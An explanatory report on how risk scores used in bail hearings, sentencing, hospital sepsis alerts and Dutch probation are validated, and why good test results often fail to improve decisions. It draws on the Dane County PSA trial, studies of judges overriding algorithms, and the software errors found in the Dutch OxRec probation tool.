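# Machine learning in high-stakes decisions such as bail and medical devices, and the failures of testing-based validation

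## What are these models, and how are they tested before use?

Courts, probation services and hospitals use statistical models to help decide whom to detain, whom to supervise and whom to treat. A learned model is a prediction rule with weights fitted to past cases. It produces a risk score, which is an estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or fall ill. Most institutions adopt such a model because it predicted well on a sample of past cases, a practice called testing-based validation. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that some deployed systems fail to improve anyone's outcomes even though they predict well on the data.

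Some US courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, in bail hearings. Before the hearing, staff look up nine facts about the arrested person, including age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. Software gives points for each fact and adds them up separately for three outcomes, according to *How the PSA Works* from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that supports the tool. The judge receives two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a flag, present or absent, for a new violent arrest. A locally written table matches these to conditions of release. The judge may also hear both lawyers and read the arresting officer's report, and according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the judge always makes the final decision.

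The Epic Sepsis Model version 2 runs inside a hospital's electronic patient record and estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It uses 66 inputs to produce a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance. When the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using this version in August 2025, by the developer's count.

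The two tools have little in common mathematically. The PSA is a short points table, which is typical of criminal justice. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on such tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most use classical statistics rather than modern machine learning. The only advanced system they found in use was the Pennsylvania parole board's random forest, which combines many decision trees. Hospitals have moved further toward machine learning. Epic's first sepsis model, from 2018, was a regression formula, while the 2022 version is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Other medical models are neural networks that read heart traces or images. All these models are usually tested the same way, because the test needs only the predictions and the outcomes.

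### From past cases to a risk score

Logistic regression is among the simplest ways to fit a risk score, and an invented example shows its parts. Suppose a court has records of several thousand people whom judges released before trial, and wants to estimate the chance that a newly arrested person will miss a hearing. It uses three inputs: *c* is 1 if another charge was pending and 0 if not, *m* is the number of hearings missed in the past two years, and *v* is 1 if the person has a prior conviction. The fitted formula is

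z = −2.2 + 0.5*c* + 0.7*m* + 0.3*v*

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a person with a pending charge, one missed hearing and a prior conviction, z = −2.2 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.7, and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^0.7), or 33%. Someone with none of the three has z = −2.2 and a risk of 10%.

A computer finds the four numbers in the first line by searching for the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. These values tend to give high estimates to people who missed court and low ones to people who came. Neural networks, which have vastly more weights, are often fitted on the same principle. The formula is easy to turn into a points table. A pending charge multiplies the odds of missing court by about 1.65, each missed hearing by about 2.0 and a conviction by about 1.35. Rounded to whole numbers, these become 2, 2 and 1 points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA's weights seem to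 have been produced this way. Rounding loses some precision, since a pending charge now counts for as much as a missed hearing.

Fitting a model also requires cases with recorded outcomes. The PSA's developers gathered 1.5 million cases but could use only about half, according to APPR's *Pretrial Readiness*, because in the rest the person had been detained or the data were incomplete.

### The held-out test

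A formula can fit the data used to build it too well, picking up chance patterns that will not recur. Analysts therefore first split the records, often at random, with perhaps 70% for fitting and 30% for testing. They fit the formula to the larger part, apply it unchanged to the people in the smaller part, and compare its predictions with what those people did.

Suppose the held-out part contains 1,000 people, of whom 200 missed court, and the analysts sort them into three groups by score.

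| Score group | Average predicted risk | People | Missed court | Came to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 400 | 20 | 380 |
| Medium | 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| High | 50% | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| All | 23% | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

If the court flags only the high group, it catches 120 of the 200 people who missed court, a sensitivity of 60%. It also flags 180 of the 800 who came, a false positive rate of 22.5%. Of the 300 people it flags, 120 missed court, so the positive predictive value is 40%. The other 60% of flags are wrong, though a reader who sees only the false positive rate might suppose that about a fifth are. The positive predictive value is the relevant figure for a judge or doctor considering a flagged person, because nobody yet knows the outcome.

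All three figures change with the threshold. If the court flags the medium group as well, sensitivity rises to 90%, the false positive rate rises to 52.5% and the positive predictive value falls to 30%. Which threshold is better depends on how bad it is to detain someone who would have come to court, compared with releasing someone who will not, and no statistic can determine that. The share of correct predictions doesn't help either, because it is higher when the court flags nobody (800 people) than when it flags only the high group (740 people).

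The AUC (area under the curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives 160,000 such pairs (200 × 800). The person who missed court is in the higher group in 97,200 of them, and the two are in the same group in 43,600. The AUC is therefore (97,200 + 21,800) / 160,000, or 0.74. That would be a good result for a bail tool. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 across six pretrial instruments, and *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on inconsistency among justice tools, cites 0.70 as one proposed standard of adequacy.

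The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual rates. The invented model's low and medium groups missed court exactly as often as predicted, but in the high group the predicted rate was 50% and the actual rate was 40%. Halving every prediction would leave the AUC at 0.74 but make the calibration far worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that few validation studies of justice tools report calibration, so a court may know that its tool ranks people fairly well without knowing whether "high risk" means a 20% or a 60% chance.

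*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Among 894 women, the AUC was 0.91, but 23% more women had cancer than the model had predicted. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without.

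Van Calster and colleagues insist that no AUC is high enough to establish whether a model is worth using. The threshold of 10% implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary major operation. Compared with giving every woman the major operation, following the model spares 296 women who do not need it and misses 20 cancers. Those 20 misses count as much as 180 unnecessary operations, which leaves a net gain equivalent to avoiding 116 unnecessary operations. By this calculation the model is worth using, though by a smaller margin than its AUC of 0.91 might suggest.

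### Internal validation, external validation and verification

Testing a model on a randomly held-out part of the same records is called internal validation, and it estimates how well the model would do on more people from the same source. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* why a check of this kind is necessary. They used samples of different sizes from a trial with 20,207 patients to fit models that predict death after injury, giving the models four real predictors and ten columns of random noise. When models fitted to small samples were tested on those same samples, their AUCs ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for a model fitted to all the patients.

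Collins and colleagues generally oppose randomly splitting the records into training and test sets. With few records, a split leaves too little data for both fitting and testing, and researchers may be tempted to split again until they get a result they like. Collins and colleagues prefer methods that reuse the data, such as cross-validation. Analysts divide the records into five or ten parts, test on each part in turn after fitting the model to the others, and average the results. They accept a simple split for very large datasets and for models that need too much computation to refit many times, including many neural networks.

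External validation tests a model on people from a place or period that its developers did not use to build it. The PSA's developers fitted their table to about 750,000 cases and then tested it on more than 500,000 from other jurisdictions. A model can pass one part of the test and fail another. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, took a formula for death within 30 days of a heart attack, fitted to 2,188 patients, and applied it to 38,642 others. The AUC was a respectable 0.81 and the total number of deaths was almost exactly as predicted, but the formula overestimated the danger for patients with predicted risks above 20%. Results also vary from place to place, which is why Collins and colleagues object to calling any model "validated". The word suggests lasting approval, but the test measures only how the model performed on one group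 of people at one time.

Neither kind of validation examines the program that staff will run. Validation checks that a model's specification predicts well, and checking that the software follows the specification is a separate step called verification. Suppose a programmer installing the bail formula above swaps the weights for missed hearings and prior convictions. A person with two missed hearings and nothing else on record would get 17% instead of 31%. The AUC in the validation report would not change, because the researchers computed it with their own code. Working a few cases by hand would expose the error, but users may never do so. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and relies on automated scoring with continuing quality checks.

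Definitions of "validation" vary, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a broad one. Its guidance on device software, reprinted by Pharmaceutical Manufacturing as *General Principles of Software Validation*, counts verification among the activities that support a conclusion that software is validated. The FDA allows many medical devices onto the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already sold.

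### What a good test result takes for granted

A good result on past cases is a reason to expect good results in use only if five assumptions hold.

1. The code is correct. For every person, the software in use returns the value that the tested formula gives for that person's true inputs.
2. The population is the same. The people scored in use have a similar mix of characteristics to the people in the test, and those with the same inputs have the outcome equally often. A difference on either count is distribution shift.
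3. The outcome is correct. What the test counted as the outcome is what the decision is meant to prevent or detect, and not a proxy label, a recorded stand-in such as arrest for crime or cost for illness, that departs from it. The outcome is also known for a fair sample of everyone who will be scored. It is not if an earlier decision, such as detention, determined whose behaviour anyone could observe, a problem that statisticians call selective labels.
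4. There are enough cases. The test included so many people with and without the outcome, in each group for which anyone makes a claim, that chance is an unlikely explanation of the result.
5. The score can improve the decision. It reaches someone who is able to act on it, it changes what that person does, and the change does more good than harm.

The invented table shows how much two of these can matter. Suppose the court moves the tool to a district where only 5% of people miss hearings, and the sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same. Among 1,000 people, the tool now flags 30 who will miss court and 214 who will come, so the positive predictive value drops from 40% to 12%. The number of cases also matters. With 200 missed hearings in the test, the margin of error around a sensitivity of 60% runs from about 53% to 67%. With 20, it runs from roughly 40% to 80%, which is too wide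 for the court to tell whether the tool is useful or poor.

The assumption about the decision is the hardest to check on old records, because they come from a time when nobody acted on the score. Accuracy after deployment cannot confirm it either. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration in use and still harm patients, an effect they call a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor predicted outlook, and the treatment would have helped, those patients do badly and the prediction looks right.

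## Do bail risk scores improve judges' decisions?

A bail score is useful only if judges make better decisions with it than without it. Researchers have examined this most closely for the PSA, the first bail score to undergo a randomized trial on real cases. Seeing the score changed some of the court officials' decisions, but defendants missed court or were arrested again about as often as they did without it.

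### What the judge receives

The PSA uses nine inputs: the person's age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, any previous misdemeanour conviction, any previous felony conviction, any previous violent conviction, missed hearings in the past two years, older missed hearings, and any previous sentence to incarceration. It does not use race or gender. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), each input earns points based on how strongly it is linked to the outcome, so the same fact can count differently towards the two scores from 1 to 6 and the violence flag.

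APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) defines its outcomes narrowly. Failure to appear means the person missed a hearing and the court responded with a warrant or similar order. New criminal activity means an arrest during release, whether or not a conviction follows.

Any recommendation to the judge comes from the local table, which APPR now calls a Release Conditions Matrix, and not from the scores themselves. The table reflects state law, local resources and how much risk local officials will accept, so two counties can recommend different treatment for people with identical scores. A validation study of the scores does not test the table.

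### The gains projected from New York records

Much of the early optimism about bail scores came from a more complex model than the PSA. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017, published in a journal in 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted a series of small decision trees to bail records from New York City. The records covered 758,027 cases, according to *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), a later study of court data. Kleinberg and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the model had made the release decisions.

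Nobody knows what the people whom judges jailed would have done if released, which makes it difficult to compare judges' decisions with a model's. This is called the selective labels problem. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with much of it by relying on the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 people, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the ten whom the model ranks as riskiest, and count the offences of the remaining 80, which are on record because all of them were released. If they offended less than the 80 whom the strict judge released, the model chose better than the strict judge.

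Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report projections that the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" in these figures mostly means missed court dates.

The records also contained evidence of judges' mistakes. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from across the whole range of risk instead of jailing the riskiest people first. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous.

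The economist Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data using weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, in work that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also summarise. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Letting the model make only the decisions where such errors occurred gave better results than leaving those decisions to judges. Letting it make every decision gave ambiguous results, which depended on how much crime a policymaker would accept in exchange for jailing fewer people.

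All these projections are for a court that follows the model's choice. In courts that use the PSA, judges see the score but can ignore it, so the New York figures show how much a good prediction might help if judges acted on it.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, decided in 2017 to introduce the PSA and test it at the same time. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The DMF, or Decision Making Framework, was the county's table for turning scores into recommendations. At a first hearing in the county, a judicial officer called a commissioner chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to return that requires no money. The commissioner can also add conditions such as regular check-ins.

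The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how cases were assigned. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for every one. The commissioner received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which numbers were pending.

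In both groups, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn statement describing the events that led to the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes mentioned the arrested person's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or the person's record. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding the PSA to this information.

The printout did affect decisions. The change was clear among people with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, the second-highest level.

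| Decision for people with a score of 5 | PSA available | PSA not available |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 25% | 23% |

Danser and colleagues followed the cases for two years and found no corresponding change in outcomes, although the county had hoped for improvements. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed hearings, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

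The trial was probably big enough to detect a large effect. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year alone, counting only each person's first arrest. With about 945 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference in arrest rates is roughly four percentage points. A fall of a quarter, as projected for New York, would have cut the arrest rate from 28% to 21%, and one year of data would very probably have been enough to detect it. The observed rates were 27.3% with the PSA and 28.0% without. This small difference was in the opposite direction from the one in the final results, which is consistent with both being due to chance.

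Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they describe as best guesses. One is that the PSA did not classify people well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail, those with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. The developers had fitted and tested the tool on hundreds of thousands of cases from elsewhere, but that did not guarantee it would separate high-risk from low-risk people there.

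The other explanation is that bail itself can deter few people. Danser and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate how people would have behaved under a different decision. They calculated that bail could deter only about 5% of those arrested, and that the commissioner's decision would not have changed whether the other 95% got into trouble.

Among 1,000 people with a score of 5, the printout led judges to move about 130 from a signature bond to cash bail. If cash bail deters 5% of those 130 from misconduct, the change prevents misconduct by roughly six or seven people. With an effect this weak, even a tool that ranked everyone's risk perfectly could achieve little by changing who gets cash bail.

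High scorers faced cash bail more often, so any misconduct it prevented would have made the PSA look like a weaker predictor than it was. This effect could not have been large, because cash bail deters only one person in twenty. Other conditions of release, such as supervision, might have hidden more of the PSA's predictive power.

### Did the commissioner sort people better?

The PSA might have improved the commissioner's decisions without changing the arrest rate, for example by sparing more harmless people from cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested for this by treating each bail decision as a prediction. They counted a decision as wrong if a person received a signature bond and was then arrested, or if a person received cash bail but would not have been arrested on a signature bond.

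Unnecessary cash bail cannot be identified in any single case, because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it. Randomization makes it possible to measure the change in how often this error occurs. Apart from chance, the two groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people receives either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail, so if the share who receive a signature bond rises by one percentage point, the share who receive unnecessary cash bail must fall by one point.

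The first-year counts from Imai and colleagues illustrate the method. Without the PSA, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) received a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) with it. The estimated reduction in unnecessary cash bail is therefore 0.7 percentage points, far too small to distinguish from zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of these data and found no significant change in either kind of error, or in the two combined. They present the results as an illustration of their method because the data cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial.

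Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in an earlier draft of the paper, give the figures for how often the commissioner and the recommendation agreed.

| Commissioner's decision | Recommendation | Commissioner did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Commissioner saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
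| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Agreement with the PSA printout rose from 70% to 75.5%, so the commissioner gave it some weight. But the share of people who received cash bail rose only from 25.2% to 25.6%. The PSA affected who received cash bail much more than how many people did, and it didn't make the selection more accurate.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the recommendation had replaced the commissioner's decision. No group in the trial worked this way, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even at best, following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, with no significant reduction in the number of people released and then arrested. The main reason, shown in the table, is that the recommendation was cash bail for about 36% of people,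 while the commissioner imposed it on about 25%.

How bad this is depends on how bad each of the two errors is compared with the other. The commissioner's decisions were clearly better than the recommendation alone if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new arrest. Many people would put the ratio lower, and in that case the data don't show which is better. The recommendation alone was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

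Some of this harshness may come from the county's table rather than the PSA. The scores only rank people, and the table sets the scores at which the recommendation changes to cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for cases where showing the PSA to the commissioner would reduce errors. They found a benefit only for people with the violence flag and fairly high scores on both scales. Restricting the PSA to those cases would have reduced the error rate by only one percentage point.

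They then put Llama 3, a language model Meta released in April 2024, in the commissioner's place. It received a description of the PSA's inputs and each person's values for them, and had to choose a signature bond or cash bail and explain the choice. It imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner did, overall and in every subgroup. The result is dated, since Llama 3 is several generations behind the models of late 2026. The model also had neither the police statement nor the lawyers' arguments.

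In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested another 2024 model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had previously given to 31 US federal judges. GPT-4o applied precedent correctly regardless of how sympathetic the defendant appeared, whereas sympathy influenced the judges. Because the task was to apply the law rather than predict behaviour, the result is weak evidence of how a language model would set bail.

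### What judges elsewhere do with a score

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million of the state's criminal cases and found that judges changed how they set bail at first, but releases rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. In a later policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac concluded that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them. The American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018) summarises the brief.

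Virginia used risk scores in sentencing, partly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the scores influenced judges' decisions, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, judges departed from the recommendations systematically. A defendant's age, marital status and employment all predicted more lenient departures, while Black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations implied. The first three patterns suggest that judges had aims other than preventing reoffending, such as showing mercy, which risk scores don't measure. The racial pattern may reflect bias.

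Some judges do not use the score at all. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) draws on interviews with 23 criminal judges and other officials in Pennsylvania, where the state had adopted a risk tool to help identify candidates for alternatives to prison. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time".

Lawyers can also leave predictions unused, even when they have good reason to want them. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that Abrams and colleagues could not measure its effect on sentences. In interviews, some defenders doubted that using it was worth changing their routine.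 Some also distrusted it because it lacked information they had.

These studies show that people often override a score, but not whether they are wrong to do so. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined that question in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had long received algorithmic bail recommendations. Lenient judges release more people, so comparing simple misconduct rates would be unfair to them. The researchers instead compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The judge had detained some of those defendants, so the researchers inferred their likely behaviour from the results of other judges with similar caseloads.

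By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done no worse by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for defendants whose records looked similar, so their advantage seems to have come from information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on release was arrested for a serious violent offence.

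In the RAND report *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that judges vary widely in how often they follow recommendations to release defendants. About 15% of judges followed them less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the less compliant judges followed the recommendations more often, courts could release more people and reduce racial disparities without affecting public safety.

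That estimate needs some care because a judge who usually follows recommendations to release is, almost by definition, lenient. The equal reoffending rates could mean that the tool identified the right people to release, or that detention was preventing little crime among these defendants. In the second case, judges might have achieved the same result by being more lenient without any tool.

### Did the judges fail the tool?

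Supporters of risk scores can blame the disappointing results on judges, arguing that the predictions were good but judges ignored or misused them, and that judges should be made to comply more often. The city that Angelova and colleagues studied fits this account well, since most of its judges would have prevented some misconduct by following the algorithm more closely. Laboratory experiments also fit it. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

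The Dane County evidence suggests that following the scores more closely would not have improved decisions. The commissioner followed the recommendation in about three quarters of cases. Full compliance would have meant more unnecessary cash bail, and it probably would not have prevented much misconduct, since bail deterred so few people. Greater compliance cannot fix a score that separates people poorly, or a bail decision that has little influence on what they do next.

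The results from the two places conflict less than they appear to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether the algorithm or the judge was better at choosing whom to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county issued them, including a threshold stricter than the commissioner's. A county could relax its table and remove some of the unnecessary cash bail, but we can't tell from the Dane County data whether the PSA would then beat the commissioner at the same rate of cash bail.

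Following the recommendations would also mean choosing between aims. In the Virginia simulations by Stevenson and Doleac, strict adherence would have shortened sentences and lowered incarceration but slightly increased reoffending. The legislature introduced the tool to imprison fewer low-risk people, so it might well accept that tradeoff, but a judge who has to answer for a particular release might not. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a rule of strict compliance would also prevent the 10% of judges who improved on the algorithm from doing so.

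A more basic weakness in blaming the judges is that courts adopted these scores as advice, which judges were by design free to reject. How well the tool works therefore depends partly on how judges respond to it, just as a drug's benefit depends on whether patients take it. A test on past cases cannot measure that response.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research as a whole that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The most favourable figures they cite come from a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, in which risk tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. The first difference would reduce an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the researchers who pooled them rated the evidence as weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi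 give more weight to the null result from Dane County.

The studies also find little support for the fear that judges will defer blindly to a machine. Judges often override the scores, and in Virginia they paid less attention to them over time. The studies do not rule out that better tools could achieve more. Nearly all the evidence comes from a few tools used in US courts, most of them simple formulas, and it cannot show whether the small effects are due to those formulas or to the way judges use advice.

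## How did a faulty risk score stay in use in Dutch probation from 2018 to 2026?

For almost eight years, the Dutch probation service calculated a reoffending score called OxRec with software that contained errors. Researchers had tested the score's formula on more than 15,000 Dutch people, but nobody had properly checked that the service's program followed it. In February 2026, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky Use of Algorithms"), a report by the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate, made the errors public. The inspectorate's investigators had read the program's source code and version history and found that the errors dated from the tool's introduction in 2018.

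### From Swedish prisons to Dutch probation

OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) estimates how likely a person is to commit any new offence, or a violent one, within one or two years. Researchers at Oxford University built it in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who had left Swedish prisons. They used Cox regression, a classical statistical method that fits weights to data on whether and how soon people reoffend. This method is far simpler than modern machine learning, but the Inspectorate regards OxRec as a high-risk AI system under EU law.

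A Dutch probation officer answers 13 questions about matters such as a person's age, past violence, work, income and drug use. The program adds up the weights for the answers and converts the total into a percentage. For general reoffending within two years, a risk below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium and anything higher as high. For violent reoffending the limits are 10% and 30%.

Officers have to complete OxRec whenever they advise a prosecutor or court about a suspect or convicted person. In 2023 and 2024 they used it about 43,500 times a year. Their advice can include conditions such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places, and a judge may take it into account when deciding on prison or early release.

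Before adopting the tool, the service asked its developers to test it on Dutch records. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for 9,072 people released from prison and 6,329 others whom probation officers had assessed in 2011 and 2012. The AUC for violent reoffending within two years was 0.68 in both groups. The Inspectorate gives 0.75 for the original Swedish study, so the tool ranked people by risk less well in the Netherlands.

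The Swedish formula also predicted far too many offences. Within two years, 44% of the Dutch former prisoners and 28% of the Dutch people who had not been in prison had reoffended, compared with 59% of former prisoners in Sweden. Fazel and colleagues therefore recalibrated the formula by lowering the starting risk and multiplying all the weights by a constant, with separate values for the two groups. Drug use kept the same weight relative to age or past violence as in the Swedish formula.

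### Three errors in the program

The most serious error was that the program swapped the formulas for detained and non-detained people. This made risk look too high for people who had not been detained and too low for those who had.

The program also wrongly treated people detained for less than six months as not detained. Because the formulas for detained and non-detained people were swapped, it then applied the formula for detained people, which was the right one. The two errors cancelled out for this group, so fixing only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

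The third error was a wrong weight for drug misuse in the calculation for general reoffending. The program used 0.512 instead of 0.571, which slightly lowered the calculated risk for everyone with a drug problem.

The formulas published by Fazel and colleagues show how much these errors could matter. For general reoffending within two years, they are:

detained: risk = 1 − 0.4450^exp(0.8604 × *s*)

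not detained: risk = 1 − 0.5612^exp(0.7741 × *s*)

Here *s* is the total of a person's weights, and exp(*x*) means e^*x*. When *s* is zero, the risk is 55.5% for a detained person and 43.9% for someone who has not been detained.

Suppose an invented person misuses drugs and has other answers that add up to −0.5. The formula also gives everyone −0.039 in place of a weight for migration background. With the correct drug weight, *s* is 0.571 − 0.5 − 0.039, or 0.032. With the program's weight, it is −0.027. The table shows the result for three people who give these answers but differ in how long they were detained. For simplicity, it leaves out the weight for length of detention, which is only in the detained formula.

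| Time in detention | Intended risk | Risk according to the program |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 56% (high) | 43% (medium) |
| Four months | 56% (high) | 55% (high) |
| None | 45% (medium) | 55% (high) |

The program ranked the person who had never been detained above the one who had spent a year in detention, when the order should have been reversed. Almost all of the difference comes from the swap, since the wrong drug weight changes each result by less than two percentage points.

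### Departures from the tested formula

Some of the problems the Inspectorate found would have remained even if the code had been correct. The weights came from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but in 2025 Dutch officers applied them to a population that included suspects who had not been convicted.

The Dutch definitions also differed from those used to fit the weights for 11 of the 13 inputs. In Sweden, for example, a person counted as employed with at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and caring for children. Fazel and colleagues acknowledged that such differences might have contributed to the weaker Dutch result, and thought more precise definitions could improve the tool's performance in practice.

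Two of the original inputs were missing. One was migration background, which the Dutch service left out because using it would have meant treating people differently by ethnicity, in breach of the constitution. Instead, everyone received 30.75% of the weight for migrants, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. That weight was negative because migrants in the Swedish data reoffended slightly less than otherwise similar people. For the invented person who spent a year in detention, the original weight would give a risk of 54% if the person were a migrant and 58% otherwise. The averaged weight gives 56% in both cases.

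The other missing input was severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch records used for the validation did not include it, so the researchers assumed that nobody had it. Only 3% of the Swedish prisoners did, so this assumption makes little difference to an average over thousands of people. But an officer assessing a person with psychosis had no way to enter it, and the person's score came out too low.

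The Inspectorate argues that the service should have refitted the whole model on Dutch data, because removing or redefining one input changes the correct weights for all the others. Fazel and colleagues had judged refitting unnecessary because, after recalibration, the total number of predicted offences matched the actual number. That match supports using the formula for the group as a whole, but the predicted risks could still be wrong for people with an uncommon characteristic such as psychosis.

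### How many scores were wrong?

To estimate the combined effect, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. It calculated the risk for each combination twice, once with the intended formula and once as the probation service's program did. The two percentages always differed, but often by too little to change the risk category.

| Category given by the program | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
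|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the program underestimated the risk in 75% of combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average. The overestimates averaged 6.2 points, and some errors in each direction exceeded 15 points. Swapping the two formulas for violent reoffending caused much smaller errors because those formulas are more alike.

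The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), puts the share of wrong assessments at about a quarter. The report's figure is 21% of possible combinations, not of people, and the simulation gave rare and common combinations equal weight.

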